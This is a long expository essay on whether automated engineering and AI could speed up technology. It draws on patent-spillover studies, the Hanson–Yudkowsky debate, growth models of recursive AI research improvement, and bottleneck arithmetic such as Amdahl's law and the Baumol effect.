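Scientists disliked Hindsight's conclusions about basic research. *Physics Today* reported in *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* that officials were considering a similar study of basic science. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that science, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced five innovations and classed about 70% of the events behind them as research done without an application in mind.

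| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for by | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 military systems, compared with their predecessors | Magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying molecules) |
| Earliest work counted | 1945 | No fixed limit |
| Latest work counted | Development of the improved system | Introduction of the innovation |
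| Science without a practical goal | 0.3% of events | About 70% of events |

Hindsight's time window excluded most of the science that TRACES counted. Hindsight estimated that basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon when it was commissioned to solve a particular problem, and 20 years or more otherwise. A study that goes back only about 20 years will therefore miss most undirected research.

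By a rough estimate from the TRACES data, counting only the 20 years before an innovation would reduce the share of research done without an application in mind from 70% of events to about half. About 70% of that research was already complete 20 years before the innovation appeared, compared with 38% of the research aimed at an application. Out of 100 events, a 20-year window would therefore include only 21 of the 70 that had no application in mind. If the other 30 followed the pattern for applied research, about 19 of them would remain.

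That is a big change, but far too small to bring the share down to 0.3%. The choice of products probably explains much of the rest. Hindsight compared each weapon with an older one, so it left out anything the two had in common, including Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. TRACES chose mostly new kinds of product and stopped at their introduction, so it left out the years of engineering that followed. Its teams also classified events independently, without a detailed common standard. Both agencies got a result that supported their own way of funding research, which is another reason for caution. Simple counts also give the transistor no more weight than a minor improvement.

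The two studies are compatible if new kinds of product depend on old science while improved versions depend mostly on recent engineering. Automated engineering could then quickly help with the many small advances that go into an improved missile or engine. It would do less to produce new science, which takes decades to reach products.

### How far progress spreads

Patents provide a much larger sample than either study. Patents cite relevant earlier patents, so economists can use citations to estimate how much each field builds on the others.

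Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, studied 1.8 million American patents from 1975 to 2004. They used citations from before 1995 to measure how strongly each field drew on others and how long the influence took. They then predicted how many patents each field would produce from 1995 onwards by combining these links with the recent number of patents in the fields it drew on.

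Their predictions accounted for 55% of the variation in patenting among 36 broad fields. That figure exaggerates the effect, because a large field tends to stay large whatever its neighbours do. Once the economists removed lasting differences in size and changes common to all fields, it fell to 14%. Among 353 narrower fields, when the prediction was 10% higher, actual patenting was 3% to 4% higher.

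For example, coatings and X-ray technology produced similar numbers of patents in 1975–84. Each relied heavily on one other field, coatings on miscellaneous chemistry and X-rays on electrical measurement. Over the next ten years, chemistry grew faster than electrical measurement. After 1995, patents in coatings grew twice as fast as those in X-rays.

Customer demand could produce a similar pattern, so the economists also tested whether growth in the fields that use a technology predicted its progress. Upstream fields mattered more. However, *Evolution and structure of technological systems* (Taalbi, 2018) found that both suppliers and users influenced Swedish innovations between 1970 and 2013. Demand probably contributes something, even if patent citations are better at detecting the influence of knowledge.

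Progress spreads unevenly across fields. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a field benefits mainly from its ten most important sources, with weaker links beyond those. Most citations stay within a field. Kerr's summary of the result in *Innovation network* (2016) is that advances can significantly affect nearby disciplines but rarely reach distant ones. Electrical devices and materials processing are near the centre of the network, while drugs are at the edge. The links also changed very little from one decade to the next, so if automated engineering helps only a few fields, we probably cannot count on new links forming quickly to spread the benefits. However, the results hold only if the data include at least some computing and communications fields, so they may partly reflect the computer boom.

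*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) analysed almost ten million American patents from 1836 to 2017, in about 650 fields. It found that fields grew faster when the fields they cited were growing faster. When the researchers rearranged the citation links at random, the correlation disappeared. They then used data up to 2002 to forecast patenting in each year from 2003 to 2017. Their errors were on average 20 percentage points smaller than those of standard forecasts based only on each field's own past, and 28 points smaller if they assumed that the neighbouring fields' future growth was known.

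They also estimated a spillover parameter, β, at between 0.85 and 0.94. In their model, if all the knowledge a field draws on, including its own, grew by 1%, the field would produce new knowledge about 0.9% faster. This is a strong effect, but the estimate may be too high. Related fields often have the same customers and depend on the same patent office, so they can grow together without learning much from one another.

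Even real spillovers can be slow. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) compared the text of 6.5 million patents and found that a burst of innovation in neighbouring fields has a fairly quick effect, while stronger links between fields take longer to help but have a more lasting effect.

### What happens when only one field speeds up

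A small example with three fields, software, machinery and medicines, shows how much could reach the others. In the model of Pichler and colleagues, the long-run growth of field *i* is

g<sub>i</sub> = αλ<sub>i</sub> + β × (weighted average growth of the fields it draws on, including itself)

λ is the growth rate of research effort in the field, and α is an elasticity, the percentage by which new knowledge increases when research effort rises by 1%. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and each field takes 60% of its ideas from itself and 20% from each of the others. If research effort grows by 2% a year everywhere, each field grows by 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 2% = 2%.

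Now suppose that automated engineering permanently doubles the growth of research effort in software to 4% a year and changes nothing else. Software eventually grows by 3.5% a year, and machinery and medicines each grow by 2.25%. For machinery, the calculation is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2.25% + 0.2 × 2.25% + 0.2 × 3.5%) = 2.25%. Each of those two gains a quarter of a percentage point, a sixth of what software gains.

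The model's equations also show how long this takes:

| Time since software research sped up | Growth in software | Growth in machinery and medicines |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 2% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 2.01% |
| 50 years | 2.8% | 2.04% |
| Eventually | 3.5% | 2.25% |

After 50 years, the other fields have received less than a fifth of their eventual gain. Stronger links spread the benefit more evenly but more slowly. With β at 0.94, and α lowered to 0.06 so that growth still starts at 2%, software would eventually grow at 2.8% and the others at 2.6%, but reaching those rates would take centuries. The model is simple and its shares are invented, so only the general pattern is worth taking seriously.

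A one-off gain spreads in a similar way. Suppose α and β are again 0.5, and automation doubles research effort in software once, after which that effort grows by 2% a year as before. All three fields eventually return to 2% growth, but software ends up 68% ahead of where it would have been. Machinery and medicines end up about 9% ahead, equal to a little over four years of ordinary progress.

The example counts only the ideas that other fields take from software. It leaves out that engineers in those fields might use the new design tools themselves, which could matter much more. If the tools doubled research effort once in all three fields, each would end up 100% ahead instead of 9% or 68%.

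## When does a tool that improves tools speed itself up?

A feedback loop in tools accelerates only if each improvement adds more than enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Toolmakers used lathes to make better lathes and engineers used computers to design better computers, but there is no sign that either field sped up as a result. In 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated why such loops usually fail to accelerate and whether AI would be different. Economists have since expressed much the same problem as an equation. On the figures available in 2026, technology as a whole falls far short of the equation's threshold for acceleration, while AI software may be close to it.

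### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two men argued. In the first post, Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing a business plan from a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. Under the plan, UberTool will spend millions on improving the tools together and keep the results for its own toolmakers. It will stop only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

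Hanson accepted that such loops exist. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and a chain of aid can lead back to the first tool. If the chain is short and its links are strong, the tools may improve very quickly for a time. He called these episodes storms and thought they usually ended soon. By his count, at most three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

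Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, then spent years leading a team that built computer tools to help it build better ones. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. If better tools could ever let a small group advance much faster than everyone else, this team should have had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In his post *Friendly Teams*, Hanson pointed out that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually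 come from a big community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled away from the rest of the world, but he put this down to how little each round of improvement helped with the next. Most of the work of writing or inventing happens in the brain, and a mouse doesn't speed that up. Suppose an inventor expects a better way of editing text to make people 20% more productive. If typing and retyping are only a tenth as much of the work as the inventor thinks, people become only 2% more productive, including when they design the next tool. Engelbart's team also relied on outsiders for chips, electricity and most new ideas. If a team makes 1% of the progress it uses, raising its own productivity by 50% speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

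Yudkowsky gave a compiler as an example of a loop that dies out. A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into instructions for a machine. Some compilers also make the code run faster, and since a compiler is a program, engineers can run it on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, the extra speed lets it find another 4%, and that lets it find another 0.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the gains add up to no more than 25%. He compared this to uranium, where a chain reaction dies out unless each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split.

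Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with a modern computer was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that most of an office worker's extra output doesn't go into making better tools, so it doesn't count toward speeding up their improvement. Similarly, someone who buys a bond and spends the interest has a higher income, but that income would grow only if they reinvested the interest. Yudkowsky thought UberTool would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders do.

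### The computer industry as a loop

Some readers thought Hanson and Yudkowsky were both looking at too small a group. Engelbart's team failed, but the computer industry adopted its ideas and made them far more powerful. Nobody could lay out a chip with two billion transistors without a recent computer. One commenter, Tim Tyler, repeatedly argued that Moore's law was already a loop of this kind, because chip engineers use computers. This fits Hanson's point about thousands of small insights, which a whole industry can supply but a laboratory can't.

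Yudkowsky suggested testing how strong the industry's loop was by changing only the tools and seeing how much the pace changed. He took Moore's law to mean that computing power doubled every 18 months. He guessed that the next doubling would take about 19 months if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, and about 17 if they had computers from ten years in the future. Computing power grows about a hundredfold in ten years at the 18-month rate, so his guess implies that a hundredfold change in the tool would alter the pace by 5% or 6%. He had never worked at Intel and invited anyone who had to correct him. He may have underestimated the effect for engineers who need software to check billions of transistors, but it would have to be much larger than he guessed for the loop to be strong.

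He then imagined that the researchers, and everyone else in the economy, were software running on the chips they designed, with robots that sped up to match. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit within three years. Yudkowsky did not think this would happen, and said that physical limits would end it. He used the example to show how much the speed of progress depends on whether engineers run on the computers they improve or only use them.

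Hanson was unconvinced. He knew of loops in which each part helps the next but growth does not accelerate. He also objected that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest growth models include, such as improvements becoming harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists usually include that difficulty like this:

g = c × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, S is research effort and c is a constant. (λ and β are the usual symbols, but they had other meanings in the model of spillovers between fields.) λ measures how much extra effort helps at the time. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the growth, but λ is often lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 2.4, the same effort produces less than a fifth as much growth once technology has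 doubled.

The condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

1. Suppose better tools raise research effort in step with technology, so that a 1% improvement in A adds 1% to S. Then S = kA, where k is another constant.
2. Putting this into the equation gives g = c × k<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>.
3. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as technology improves. If they are equal, growth stays constant. If λ is smaller, growth fades.

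Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research effort, so growth accelerates only when r is greater than 1. Economists can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This works when growth stays steady while effort increases, because S<sup>λ</sup> must then grow at the same rate as A<sup>β</sup>, so technology grows r times as fast as effort.

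For the economy as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.31. The values come from Bloom and colleagues' data for 1930 to 2015, although the 0.75 is an assumption. It makes little difference to r: with λ at 1, the same data put β at 3.1 and r at 0.32. In these data, research effort grew by about 4% a year and technology by about 1.25%. (Technology here means total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. It grows more slowly than the 2% a year for labour-augmenting technology.)

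Suppose automated engineering made research effort ten times as large across the whole economy, and that effort then went on growing by 4% a year. Growth in technology would at first be 10<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 5.6, times as fast. It would not stay there:

| Time since effort rose tenfold | Growth in technology per year | Level compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7.0% | The same |
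| 10 years | 3.2% | 1.4 times |
| 25 years | 2.0% | 1.7 times |
| 50 years | 1.5% | 1.9 times |
| Eventually | 1.25% | 2.05 times |

This one-off gain equals nearly 60 years of ordinary progress, but most people would expect much more from ten times the research. The three-field example, in which doubling research effort everywhere left every field 100% ahead, in effect assumed that r was 1. With r at 0.31, doubling effort would leave technology only 24% ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse still forecast a century of progress in a decade because they expect AI to keep multiplying research effort every year.

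The tenfold rise in that example came from outside the loop. With an r of 0.31, the loop cannot sustain itself. If better technology raises effort in proportion, and the number of researchers and everything else stays fixed, each doubling of technology takes about three times as long as the one before.

The loop could still raise growth permanently if the number of researchers kept growing by 4% a year. The arithmetic is like that of the compiler. Each 1% improvement leads to another 0.31%, which leads to about another 0.1%, and so on, for a total of 1.45%. Growth would settle at about 1.8% a year instead of 1.25%. So a loop can be much too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but still strong enough to raise the growth rate permanently, which is the middle claim.

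However, that result makes the generous assumption that tools in every field add 1% to research effort for every 1% improvement in technology. This 1% would have to come on top of the help researchers got from tools in the past, which the historical figures already include.

Chips show why the assumption matters. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort, so r was about 5. With r that high, chip progress should have accelerated if research effort had grown as fast as transistor counts. But people still did most of the research, so doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the research effort.

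The full condition is therefore that r, multiplied by the percentage by which effort rises for each 1% improvement in the technology, exceeds 1. For chips, effort would have had to rise by more than about 0.2% for each 1% improvement. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implies a rise of roughly 0.01%, if λ is 1. His imaginary researchers who ran on their own chips would have met the condition easily. Each doubling would have taken them 57% as long as the last, even after allowing for the growing difficulty of chip research.

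### Estimates for AI software

AI research could come closer to that imaginary case than any earlier technology has. If AI systems did all of it, better software would directly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. Software that needs half as much computing to run would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. If software instead needed half as much computing to train, the company could build more capable researchers. In the second case they assume that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion, an assumption they admit is questionable.

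The automated workforce would be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, in a day. In one set of tests, a model used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. A leading AI company now employs a few thousand human researchers. The estimate assumes that automated expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

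A big workforce alone would produce a one-off gain. Progress would keep accelerating after that only if r were above 1. Chan and colleagues report estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI software, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the feedback loop would fade.

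Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then multiply the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. Training efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. Starting from that rate, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it.

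| | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, if effort rises in step with technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | 0.75 (assumed) | 2.4 | 0.31 | 3.1 times the last |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 1 (assumed) | 0.19 | 5.2 | 57% of the last |
| AI software, average of three areas | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 76% of the last |

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, even though in most fields some of their work would overlap. The estimate may be too high because it includes some of the effect of computing power, which was growing quickly over the same period. If λ were 0.75 and r were still 1.4, progress would take about two and a half years to become ten times as fast. That would still be extremely quick, so the more important doubt is about r.

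Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Some advances, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, work well only with a great deal of computing. If the supply of computing stopped growing, r would probably be lower than in the past. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools better, and including these would raise r. It could also be higher if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, since gains in ability would then matter more than the estimates assume.

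It is also hard to measure r. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses researchers in neighbouring areas whose work also helped. Nobody knows the best way to measure software quality, and the value of r depends on which measure is used. Economists have tested these models only on growth of a few per cent a year. Even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits.

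### Has the loop in AI research become strong enough?

All of this describes what would happen after full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself while people and AI share the work. It draws AI research as a diagram in which arrows connect each input to whatever it affects, and gives every arrow an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak arrow weakens the whole loop. The paper then adds up the strengths of all the loops. If the sum is greater than 1, algorithms that are 1% better lead to improvements that are more than 1% larger, and progress in AI algorithms accelerates by itself.

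Their baseline model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms make the next improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps improve the algorithms. If research effort rises in step with technology, the first loop has a strength of 1 − β and the second a strength of λ, so their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, the same condition as before. With the values for the whole economy, the sum is −1.4 + 0.75, or −0.65. With the averages for AI software, it is −0.01 + 1.40, or 1.39.

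To apply this to current AI research, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three quantities that have to multiply to more than 1:

1. The returns to research effort, r. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of staff and the computing available for experiments, which puts r at about 1.
2. The effect of better algorithms on what AI can do. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about seven points to it.
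3. The effect of more capable AI on research effort. There is almost no direct evidence about this.

Since r is about 1, those seven points would have to triple research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

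Each one-point rise in model score has so far made engineers an estimated 9% more productive. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

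Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. Engineers' work is also only part of research, which needs computing for experiments too. Correcting for both would put the true effect on research further below 15%.

But 9% is an average, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would make r about 2 and cut the threshold to about 7%, less than the estimated gain. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding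 models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in early 2026, but it can't show how far short the loop fell. Chan and colleagues think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Revenue can add another loop. More capable AI earns its maker more revenue, which the company can spend on computing and data to make the next system more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total above 1 even if the research loop alone fell short. It already operates inside AI companies, although they still rely largely on investors' money. But it requires the company to keep buying more chips, so this would not be better design speeding itself up.

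### Narrow capabilities and temporary spurts

An AI system could become very good at improving AI algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's effect on medicines or power stations hardly changed.

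Broad capabilities would accelerate too if each gain in efficiency added as much to them as the last one had, but each might add less. Computers can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI systems can practise such tasks millions of times. But good data on how to run a factory is scarce, and a bad decision there may take months to show. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in software, mathematics, games and similar fields, perhaps with some breakthroughs in computational chemistry.

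So far, the Epoch index has risen steadily as developers have used more computing, with no clear sign of the gains getting smaller. But its benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to check, so it could easily miss a slowdown in broad capabilities. A narrow system might also find a way for AI to learn from much less data, and progress could then spread quickly to fields where data are scarce.

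Even within AI research, an acceleration may not last. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing, 50 on each of two processes, and AI can improve only the second. If AI doubles the efficiency of that process three times, the total falls to 75 units, then 62.5, then about 56, so the efficiency of the whole run rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%. Even if each doubling came sooner than the last, the total could never fall below 50 units, so the run could at best become twice as efficient. The same arithmetic explains why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

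Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It ends when the process that AI can't improve takes up most of the cost, unless AI learns to improve that process too. It can also end because a process is nearly as good as it can get. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Hanson's storms that soon ran out may have been such spurts. While a spurt lasts, it can look just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

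METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply. But their returns then fell much faster than people's, and they had almost stopped finding improvements by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run on one small problem, and a newer model might get further before stalling.

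## What else must speed up when design does?

Faster design shortens a project by at most the time that design used to take, unless it also saves work elsewhere. Similarly, growth spurts in AI research end when a process that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost. In other fields, the slow work includes building products, testing them and getting permission to sell them. Forecasts for the whole economy differ mainly over how soon machines will do that work too.

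### The arithmetic of one project

Suppose design takes 30% of the time needed to develop a product. If it becomes instant, the other 70% remains, so the project finishes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. If design becomes ten times faster, it still takes 3% of the old total, and the project finishes 1/0.73, or 1.37, times as fast. In general, if design takes a share d of the time and becomes k times faster, the speed-up is

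1 / (1 − d + d/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

| Share of time spent on design | Speed-up if design is ten times faster | Speed-up if design is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. In the 30% case, making design another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 1.37 to 1.42.

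The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that speeding up design doesn't change the others, but a better design can also reduce testing. The diesel-engine maker went through at least three rounds of design, analysis and testing before releasing an engine, and a design with fewer faults might need only two. If testing takes 40% of a project and better simulation halves it, instant design makes the project twice as fast instead of 1.43 times as fast. But if engineers can finish the design while the company is still waiting for a factory or a permit, faster design may save no time.

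A company can also use the extra speed to start more projects, or to compare ten designs instead of one. Customers then get more products or better ones, though each may take almost as long as before.

### Airliners before and after CAD

Boeing's engineers drew the 747 on paper, and the company built a full-size mock-up to check that the parts fitted together. For the 777, the engineers modelled the whole aircraft in three dimensions and checked on screen for clashes between parts. This worked so well that Boeing built only a mock-up of the nose. For the 787, they shared their computer models with suppliers around the world and simulated the assembly.

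| Airliner | Launch | First flight | First service | Launch to first service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | April 1966 | February 1969 | January 1970 | 45 months |
| Boeing 777 | October 1990 | June 1994 | June 1995 | 56 months |
| Boeing 787 | April 2004 | December 2009 | October 2011 | 90 months |

Development took longer after Boeing adopted CAD, but that doesn't mean CAD slowed it down. The 787 was an unusually troubled project. Suppliers delivered unfinished sections, fasteners ran short and machinists went on strike. In 2009 a ground test also showed more strain where the wings meet the body than Boeing's computer model had predicted. Better design software could have prevented the strain problem, but not the strike.

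Boeing's original plan for the 787 is a fairer comparison. Boeing expected to deliver the first aircraft in May 2008, 49 months after launch. Even if everything had gone well, the 787 would have taken slightly longer than an aircraft that engineers had drawn by hand four decades earlier.

The later aircraft were also harder to develop. Boeing wanted the twin-engined 777 to be allowed to fly far from any airport as soon as it entered service, which required extra testing. The company made most of the 787's structure from carbon-fibre composite. Nobody knows how long either aircraft would have taken without CAD. As in chip design, engineers seem to have used better tools to attempt more ambitious products. The tools probably saved a lot of work, since Boeing reported cutting changes and errors on the 777 by more than its target of half. But the time from first flight to first service rose from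 11 months for the 747 to 12 for the 777 and 22 for the 787.

### A drug designed with AI

Medicines spend even more of their development time in tests. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company says it went from looking for a protein to choosing the drug in about 18 months, finishing in early 2021, and that this stage often takes two and a half to four years.

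The drug then had to go through trials. In one with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is promising, but the trial was too small and too short to settle whether the drug works. Insilico gave the first dose in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

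Approval would then come about 9 years after the molecule was chosen, and the whole project would take about 10.5 years. If AI saved 1 to 2.5 years at the start, the project will finish 1.1 to 1.24 times as fast as it would have without AI. Instant design would have saved only another 1.5 years. Trials of earlier drugs for the disease followed each patient for a year because doctors need to see whether the lungs decline more slowly, and a faster computer doesn't shorten that year.

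Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that biomedical research has many delays of this kind. Getting a grant funded, for example, takes 12 to 18 months. Blekhman also argues that most of the tasks AI now automates, such as searching the literature and analysing data, were not limiting how fast research moved.

But AI could produce more medicines without making trials any shorter. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. The early evidence is mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is better than the industry's usual record. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, the success rate was about 40%, close to the industry's usual rate, though very few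 of these drugs had finished that phase.

### Drexler's answer about experiments

Drexler expected experiments to slow automated engineers down less than people would think, for two reasons. The first was that most experiments are needed "because bulk technology is unruly". Nobody can predict how a new alloy will behave when forged and then bent ten million times, because tiny cracks weaken the metal and their effect depends on details of how it was processed. Assemblers would put every atom where the designer wanted it, so engineers could rely on calculation. They would experiment only when that was quicker or cheaper, or occasionally when they lacked some basic knowledge.

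His other reason was speed. Projects today wait for special parts and deliveries. Drexler thought an AI system would design its apparatus in seconds, and assemblers would build it in minutes if it was about the size of a living cell. Tiny manipulators would make a million movements a second, and running a million ordinary experiments at once would be easy.

Both reasons depend on molecular manufacturing as well as automated design. Without assemblers, someone still has to make the alloy and bend it. A machine needs more than two days to bend it ten million times at 50 bends a second, and 116 days at one bend a second. An engineer with a hundred machines can test a hundred alloys at once, but each test still takes just as long.

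Drexler expected automated engineering and molecular technology to develop in parallel, with engineers designing devices before anyone could build them. Better design tools would bring assemblers sooner and have more designs ready for them to build. He did not claim that design software alone would be enough, and his forecast of a "great upward leap" assumes that construction and experiments become almost as fast as design. The forecast is therefore poor support for the claim that automated engineering would speed up technology by itself.

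Software, though, already comes close to meeting Drexler's conditions. Every copy of a program is exact, nobody has to wait for parts, and a computer can run thousands of tests in minutes. His argument should therefore apply better to software than to products that people have to manufacture, test for wear or try on patients.

### Slow tasks in a whole economy

The same arithmetic can apply to an economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat everything an economy produces as the result of many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. Their equation is

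Y = A × (average of X<sup>ρ</sup> over all tasks)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is total output, X is the amount of each task that gets done, and A is the general level of technology. The number ρ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the scarcest tasks limit total output. If ρ is −1, the equation becomes Amdahl's law, and making 30% of tasks ten times as productive raises output to 1.37 times its earlier level, as in the project.

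Suppose that 30% of tasks now improve by 20% a year while the rest continue to improve by 2%. If ρ is −1 and people and equipment stay where they are, growth jumps and then fades:

| Time since the fast tasks sped up | Growth in output over the next year | Output compared with 2% growth throughout |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.8% | The same |
| 5 years | 4.5% | 1.20 times |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 1.32 times |
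| 20 years | 2.3% | 1.41 times |
| Eventually | 2% | 1.43 times |

The fast tasks keep improving by 20% a year, but they become so cheap that their share of spending falls from 30% to under 2% in two decades. After that, further improvement in them adds little to overall growth. Because of this, known as the Baumol effect, a permanent speed-up in some tasks gives the economy only a one-off gain.

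The gain is larger if workers can change tasks. If everyone who did the automated tasks moves to the slow ones, each slow task gets 43% more labour, and output is eventually 2.04 times as high instead of 1.43 times. In an engineering firm, designers would have to become test engineers, which is easier in some trades than in others.

In one version of their model, Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, yet it grows at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of its income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. This outcome is possible under the model's assumptions, but the economists say they don't know enough about how automation proceeds to tell whether it will happen. Slow tasks can also prevent explosive growth when machines automate research,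 unless machines automate every task.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks weak links. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and growth did not speed up with electricity, antibiotics or the internet. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a talk with the same title, Jones suggested that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same for a while. He also thinks a real acceleration is distinctly possible, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

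Jones also pointed out that software is about 2% of the economy, so an infinite amount of it would make people only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives another of his examples, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. These figures depend heavily on ρ. If half of all tasks became free and no workers moved to other tasks, the equation implies that output would rise by 19% with ρ at −4 but double with ρ at −1. The 2% for software fits −1 better, so the 19% is better treated as an example of how tight the bottlenecks could be.

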